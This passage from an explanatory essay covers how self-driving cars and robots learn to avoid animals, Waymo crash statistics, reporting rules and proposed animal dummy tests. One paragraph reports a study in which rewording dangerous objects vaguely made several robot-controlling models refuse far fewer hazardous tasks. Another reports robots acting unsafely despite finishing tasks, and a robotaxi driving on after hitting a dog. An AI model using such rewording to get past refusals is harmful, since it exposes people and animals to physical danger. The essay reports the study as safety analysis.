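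Self-driving cars can learn by imitation too. Engineers record images of the road along with the human driver's steering and braking, and train a neural network to predict the driver's actions from the images. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University taught a van to steer this way in the late 1980s.

Small mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each of *T* steps, and a mistake puts the car in a situation that doesn't appear in the recordings of human drivers. Every later step may then go wrong too, so the expected number of bad steps can reach about *εT*²/2 instead of *εT*. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 5 bad steps instead of 0.1. In 2018 Mayank Bansal and colleagues at Waymo found that even 30 million examples of good driving were not enough, so they added artificial examples in which the car had drifted out of position,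 along with penalties for collisions.

With squirrels, the network may imitate people too well. In an invented example, 90% of drivers don't brake for a squirrel and 10% brake at 5 m/s². A network that minimises its average squared error will predict the mean, 0.5 m/s². Over 15 metres, this slows the car from 25 mph to about 23, which does very little to protect the squirrel. A network that learns the probabilities instead will drive on without braking nine times out of ten. More recordings wouldn't fix this, because they would only make the network imitate drivers more accurately.

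The recordings also don't show why people drove on. Some never saw the squirrel, some had a lorry close behind, and some didn't care. A car that copied them would copy the effects of human limitations, even though it has better sensors and faster reactions. Some drivers even try to hit animals. Paul Ashley and colleagues put imitation snakes and turtles on a Canadian road, and estimated in 2007 that nearly 3% of drivers hit them on purpose.

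Engineers can remove bad examples, or keep only those in which an attentive driver braked when it was safe to. They can also let the network practise in simulation and reward it for avoiding harm, though someone still has to decide how large the penalty for hitting a squirrel should be. In 2022 Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo combined imitation with this kind of practice. In the hardest scenes, the resulting system had over a third fewer collisions and other safety failures than one trained by imitation alone.

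### Practising with simulated animals

Simulation is especially useful for teaching cars about animals because animals are rare in recordings. If a cat runs out on one street in 100,000, a fleet has to drive down about a billion streets to collect 10,000 examples. A simulator can produce a cat every time and vary its coat, the light and the distance to the car behind without endangering a real animal. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator that generates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have almost never encountered, such as an elephant in the road.

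A simulated animal also has to move like a real one. Squirrels often turn back halfway across the road. If the simulated ones always run straight across, the network may learn to steer behind them, which is where a real squirrel is likely to go. Engineers can check for this by testing the network on recordings of real encounters that they left out of training. They also have to train it on plenty of empty streets, or it may learn to brake when no animal is there.

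### Written rules and learned behaviour compared

The table compares four ways of teaching a machine to spare a squirrel.

| Method | Does it cover cases nobody foresaw? | Is the behaviour predictable? | Can people inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | No | Yes, if the sensors are right | Yes, line by line |
| Penalty for side effects | Partly, if *d* registers the harm | Only in simple settings | The formula, but not every consequence |
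| Robot constitution | Often | Less so, because a model interprets it | The text, but not how the model will apply it |
| Imitation of people | Only cases similar to the examples | Usually in familiar situations | Only by testing |

Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions partly because people can read and edit them. An owner who disagrees with the rule about eggs can change it. This isn't possible with a network that has learned from drivers how to respond to squirrels, because it contains no written rule to edit. But the researchers acknowledge that no constitution can cover every case, so the model still needs common sense to apply it.

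A readable rule doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour either. Chang and colleagues replaced the names of dangerous objects in their instructions with vague phrases such as "the brown shape". GPT-6 Luna then refused only 36% of the hazardous tasks it had refused in the original wording, and Kimi K3 only 17%. The strongest models still refused at least 92%.

Learned behaviour can be unpredictable even when a robot seems competent, so a buyer who checks only whether it finishes its tasks could miss unsafe behaviour. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark in which robots that completed more than 90% of their tasks still did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts.

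For a robot vacuum cleaner, a decision tree is probably enough. A household robot with arms needs broader principles, as well as a separate check on its actions and limits on its force that no language model can override. A car can learn most of its driving from people, but its designers should explicitly set how much weight it gives to animals and publish that weight.

They should also publish how the car behaves, because a weight in a formula has no effect if the rest of the software doesn't use it. Testers could run 10,000 simulations with a squirrel in front of the car and nothing behind it, and count how often the car brakes. The same test could be used on any company's car, whether it learned from people or follows written rules.

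## Whether the machines do less harm than people

Waymo's robotaxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Nobody knows whether they also kill fewer animals, because the counts are small and there is no good record of the animals that human drivers run over. There is even less evidence on robot vacuum cleaners. A robot that vacuums daily covers the floor seven times as often as a person who vacuums weekly, so it may well suck up more insects, but nobody has counted them.

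### Injuries to people

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
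| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, when human drivers would have done so in about 93.

Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates, leaving out freeways and vehicles such as lorries. It raises the number of injury crashes because the police never hear about roughly 32% of them. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

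Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no such adjustment.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked the comparison by a different method. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, with police records. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

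The two methods' estimates differ most for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the areas compared, since the IIHS counted the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers by either method, but how many fewer depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with.

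Teoh and colleagues also note that nearly half the Waymos in the crashes they counted were empty, so there were fewer people on board to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen just as much. Teoh and colleagues add that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Because that average reflects how people actually drive, it is the right comparison for judging what robotaxis have changed, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat.

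Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results may not carry over to country lanes, where there are more deer and hedgehogs.

The main measures all count injured people or inflated airbags. A cat's death changes none of them, because a cat is too light to set off an airbag. In the notes to an earlier release of its data, Waymo (2025) classed three collisions with small animals as changing the car's speed by less than 1 mph, which is the mildest kind of crash on a scale meant to reflect harm to the people in the car.

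### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old who had stepped out from behind an SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries and walked to the pavement. Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

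Starting to brake a fraction of a second earlier explains that difference. At the hard braking assumed earlier, 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, while slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. Waymo's imaginary driver therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, which at 17 mph is 0.3 seconds. A machine could plausibly react that much faster than a person. The gain is large because a car at 14 mph carries more than five times as much kinetic energy as at 6 mph.

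But the model starts the human driver at the same speed as the robotaxi. Children were arriving at the school, and a careful driver might have slowed down before reaching the SUV. On the same assumptions, the Waymo needed only about another half a metre to stop. If it also took half a second to react, it would have stopped in time from 16 mph.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the child much more. So the Waymo probably did better than an average driver or an attentive driver travelling at 17 mph, but perhaps not better than an attentive driver who had slowed down for the school.

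The road safety regulator, NHTSA, and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations. NHTSA said it would examine whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Neither agency appears to have published its conclusions.

### Animals that robotaxis have hit

In May 2023 a Waymo car with a test driver on board killed a small dog in San Francisco. The company said that its software had identified the dog, which ran out from behind a parked vehicle, but that the car could not avoid it.

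The dog that a Waymo hit in San Francisco on 30 November 2025 was also small and off its lead. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reports a passenger's account from Reddit. The car drove on while his children cried and his wife screamed, and he tapped at the screen but couldn't work out how to stop the car. He wasn't sure that a human driver would have avoided the dog, but he was sure that one would have reacted to a bump and a car full of screaming people. The city's animal control agency heard that the owners had the dog put down, but couldn't confirm it.

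Companies must report some crashes to NHTSA, and the website Platform Aeronaut republishes the reports. The table lists the collisions with animals that appear there for the year to June 2026. KitKat's entry is based on a report whose time fits his death, and the details about him come from news coverage.

| When | Where | Animal | Car's speed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, 2.45 a.m. | Austin | Domestic animal | 16 mph | Came out in front of a parked vehicle |
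| September 2025, 11.34 p.m. | Austin | Domestic animal | 26 mph | Came out from behind a parked vehicle |
| October 2025, 11.40 p.m. | San Francisco | KitKat | Pulling away | Was under the car |
| November 2025, 8.17 p.m. | San Francisco | Dog | 20 mph | Was in the car's lane |
| May 2026, 1.03 a.m. | Burlingame | Deer | 48 mph | Ran into the road |
| May 2026, 1.15 p.m. | Los Angeles | Domestic animal | 28 mph | Ran into the road, and the car slowed |
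| June 2026, 11.18 p.m. | San Francisco | Dog | 16 mph | Came out between parked cars, and the car slowed and moved left |

Six of the seven happened after dark, and in three the animal came out from between parked vehicles. In one of the Austin reports on Platform Aeronaut, the car was doing 26 mph on a narrow stretch of road with vehicles parked on both sides. As in Santa Monica, a lower speed might have helped more than a faster reaction.

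Another report shows that braking for an animal can hurt people. In December 2025 a dog ran into a road in Phoenix, and a Waymo slowed down and began moving into the next lane to avoid it. According to the copy on Platform Aeronaut, the Waymo then collided with a car that had been travelling behind it, and someone went to hospital with a minor injury. One case can't show how often this happens. In Waymo's data, its cars have 48% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries than human drivers, a much smaller improvement than the 96% for crashes at junctions. If the cars brake for animals more readily than people do, this hasn't been enough to give them more rear-end injury crashes overall.

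### Are Waymos "pet destroyers"?

Elon Musk said in a livestreamed interview in October 2026 that Waymos "are like pet destroyers" and "do run over a lot of pets". Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail article, checked this against federal data. Waymo reported at least nine crashes with animals between July 2025 and July 2026, and described six of the animals as domestic. Tesla reported one crash with an animal, which happened with a safety monitor in the car.

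Waymo had driven 96 million driverless miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, so it drove about 175 million in the following year. Its cars had one reported collision with an animal for every 19 million miles that year, and one with a domestic animal for every 29 million. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would need more than 2,000 years to cover 29 million miles. Some collisions are surely missing from the reports, since a car might not detect a kitten under its wheel, but these figures make "a lot of pets" hard to defend.

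Tesla's single collision doesn't show that its cars are safer for animals. To match Waymo's rate with one collision, its robotaxis would have had to drive about 19 million miles in the same period. They had driven about 500,000 miles by November 2025, according to a chart in the company's earnings report. Of the major robotaxi operators, only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the others' rates properly. Opening hours also affect the comparison, since five of the seven collisions in the table happened between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., and Tesla's Austin service closed at 11 p.m. in early October 2026.

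Human drivers are the more important comparison. The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the city keeps no count of animals killed by cars. A spokeswoman for its animal control agency estimated that cars kill hundreds each year. That week the agency's cooler held the bodies of 12 cats, all thought to have been hit by cars in recent weeks.

If "hundreds" means 300 and people drive 3 billion miles a year in the city, human drivers kill roughly one animal every 10 million miles. Waymo drove about 52 million miles in the Bay Area in the year to June 2026. At that rate, human drivers would have killed about five animals over the same distance. The table lists three Waymo collisions in San Francisco in that time.

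Three is fewer than five, but this is very weak evidence that Waymo does better. If a fleet should expect *λ* collisions in a year, and each happens independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* is given by the Poisson formula:

*P*(*k*) = *λ*ᵏe^(−*λ*)/*k*!

If the expected number of collisions were 0.6, there would be a 2% chance of seeing three or more, and if it were 8.8, there would be a 2% chance of seeing three or fewer. Three collisions are therefore compatible with a true expected number between about 0.6 and 8.8. This range is called a 95% confidence interval, and the next table gives it for other counts.

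| Collisions counted | Plausible range for the true expectation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 9 | 4.1 to 17 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Human drivers would have killed five animals, and Waymo's true rate could be between about 88% lower and 67% higher. The calculation also compares Waymo's reported collisions, which some animals survive, with dead animals that someone found. Many injured cats crawl away and die where nobody counts them, so the figure for human drivers is probably too low.

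If Waymo's cars hit half as many animals per mile as human drivers do, they would need to drive roughly 160 million miles in San Francisco before the difference could be distinguished from chance. At Waymo's recent pace, that would take about three years. The least reliable figure would then be the estimate for human drivers, which the city could improve cheaply by recording every animal its staff collect from the road.

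The 93% reduction for pedestrians can't be assumed to apply to cats. Waymo's fast reactions and sensors that work at night should help with both, but a cat is much smaller than a pedestrian and can hide under the car, and a planner may give it little weight. Judging from the engineering, I think Waymo likely kills fewer animals, at least among those that cross in plain view, but the crash data don't show how many fewer.

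### What companies must report

NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting has two main parts. As Teoh and colleagues describe it, the first covers crashes with a death, a trip to hospital, a towed vehicle, an inflated airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. The second covers lesser crashes, which used to include any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. From 16 June 2025, an amendment set a minimum amount of property damage for these crashes, similar to the threshold of about $1,000 at which many states require human drivers to report a crash.

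None of these criteria counts injury to an animal, so a company must report a collision that kills a cat only if it also hurts a person or does enough damage. Waymo has kept reporting collisions with animals since the amendment, perhaps including some that it didn't have to report. Another company could follow the order exactly and report fewer, which would make its cars look safer for animals than Waymo's.

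NHTSA's crash report form has no suitable field for an injured animal. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces an entry that fits the case of the dog hit in San Francisco in November 2025. The description says that the animal "sustained injuries", but the box for the worst injury reads "Property Damage. No Injured Reported". The day and the street are blacked out, so an owner looking for the car that hit a missing cat would have trouble recognising such an entry. Tesla withheld its descriptions altogether as confidential business information, Fortune (2026) reported in February, but an account of one of its cars hitting a dog has since come out.

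Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report any crash that causes a death, an injury or property damage of any amount, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The state's law treats dogs as personal property, so an injured dog arguably counts as property damage, but this reasoning doesn't extend to wild animals such as raccoons.

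NHTSA could fix much of this by adding a section to its form for the species, whether the animal survived, how far away the car first detected it, and how fast the car was going when it braked. Companies already have most of these details in their recordings. The detection distance would be the most useful entry, because it separates cars that failed to detect an animal from cars that detected it but had no room to stop.

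### What approval tests measure

No American authority tests a new car model before it goes on sale. Makers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. It is now investigating Tesla's Cybercab while revising the standards to suit driverless cars, according to *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026).

One of those standards, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires automatic braking for pedestrians. As adopted, it applies to nearly all new cars from September 2029. Testers drive the car towards adult dummies by day and by night, and towards a child-sized dummy that runs out from behind parked cars. The car must stop without touching them. It must also avoid false alarms, such as braking hard for a steel plate lying in the road.

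Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, overhauled its tests for 2026 and uses dummies of adults, a child, cyclists and a motorcyclist. A United Nations regulation on cars that drive themselves on motorways also includes a test with a pedestrian dummy. Neither appears to use an animal as a standard target. The child dummy is about 1.15 metres tall, more than four times the height of a cat, so a car could pass every test even if it never reacts to anything the size of a cat.

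The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles and the UN's newer rules for automated driving in general rely less on fixed tests. The developer must present evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and the authority examines that evidence and runs its own checks. The authority could ask about cats without any change in the law, but it isn't required to. The safety standard for robot vacuum cleaners doesn't include a pet test either.

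### What a useful animal test would need

The dummy has to resemble an animal to every sensor the car uses. Its fur should reflect laser light as a cat's does, its radar echo should be weak, and it should be slightly warmer than the road for thermal cameras. Testers would need at least a cat, a kitten and a medium-sized dog, in grey and black and in colours that stand out. The dummies should be soft, so that testers don't hesitate to run tests that may end in a collision.

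The dummy should sometimes sit still, sometimes cross, and sometimes turn back halfway. The distance at which it appears matters even more. From 20 mph, a car that reacts in half a second can stop in about 10 metres, while a person who takes 1.5 seconds needs about 19. If the dummy appears 5 metres ahead, both will hit it, and at 40 metres in daylight both should stop. The most informative distances are in between, where the car can stop in time but a person would hit the animal.

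It would help to have human volunteers drive the same test course as the robotaxis. Crash records will take years to show whether robotaxis hit fewer cats than human drivers do, but track tests could give a first answer in a few weeks. The volunteers shouldn't know that the test is about animals, or they will drive more attentively than usual. Some runs should have plastic bags, heaps of leaves or an empty road instead of a dummy animal, since a car that brakes for everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In other runs, a second vehicle should follow closely while testers record how hard the car in front brakes.

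Testers should publish the speed at impact and the distance at which the car first responded, not just a pass or a fail. They also need many runs. A car that avoids the dummy five times out of five could still have a failure rate as high as 45%. That plausible maximum falls to about 10% after 30 runs without a failure, and to 1% after 300. Three hundred runs for every combination of coat, light and speed would be too many for a test track, so testers could do most of them in a simulator. They could use the track to check that the simulated cats give the same results as the dummies.
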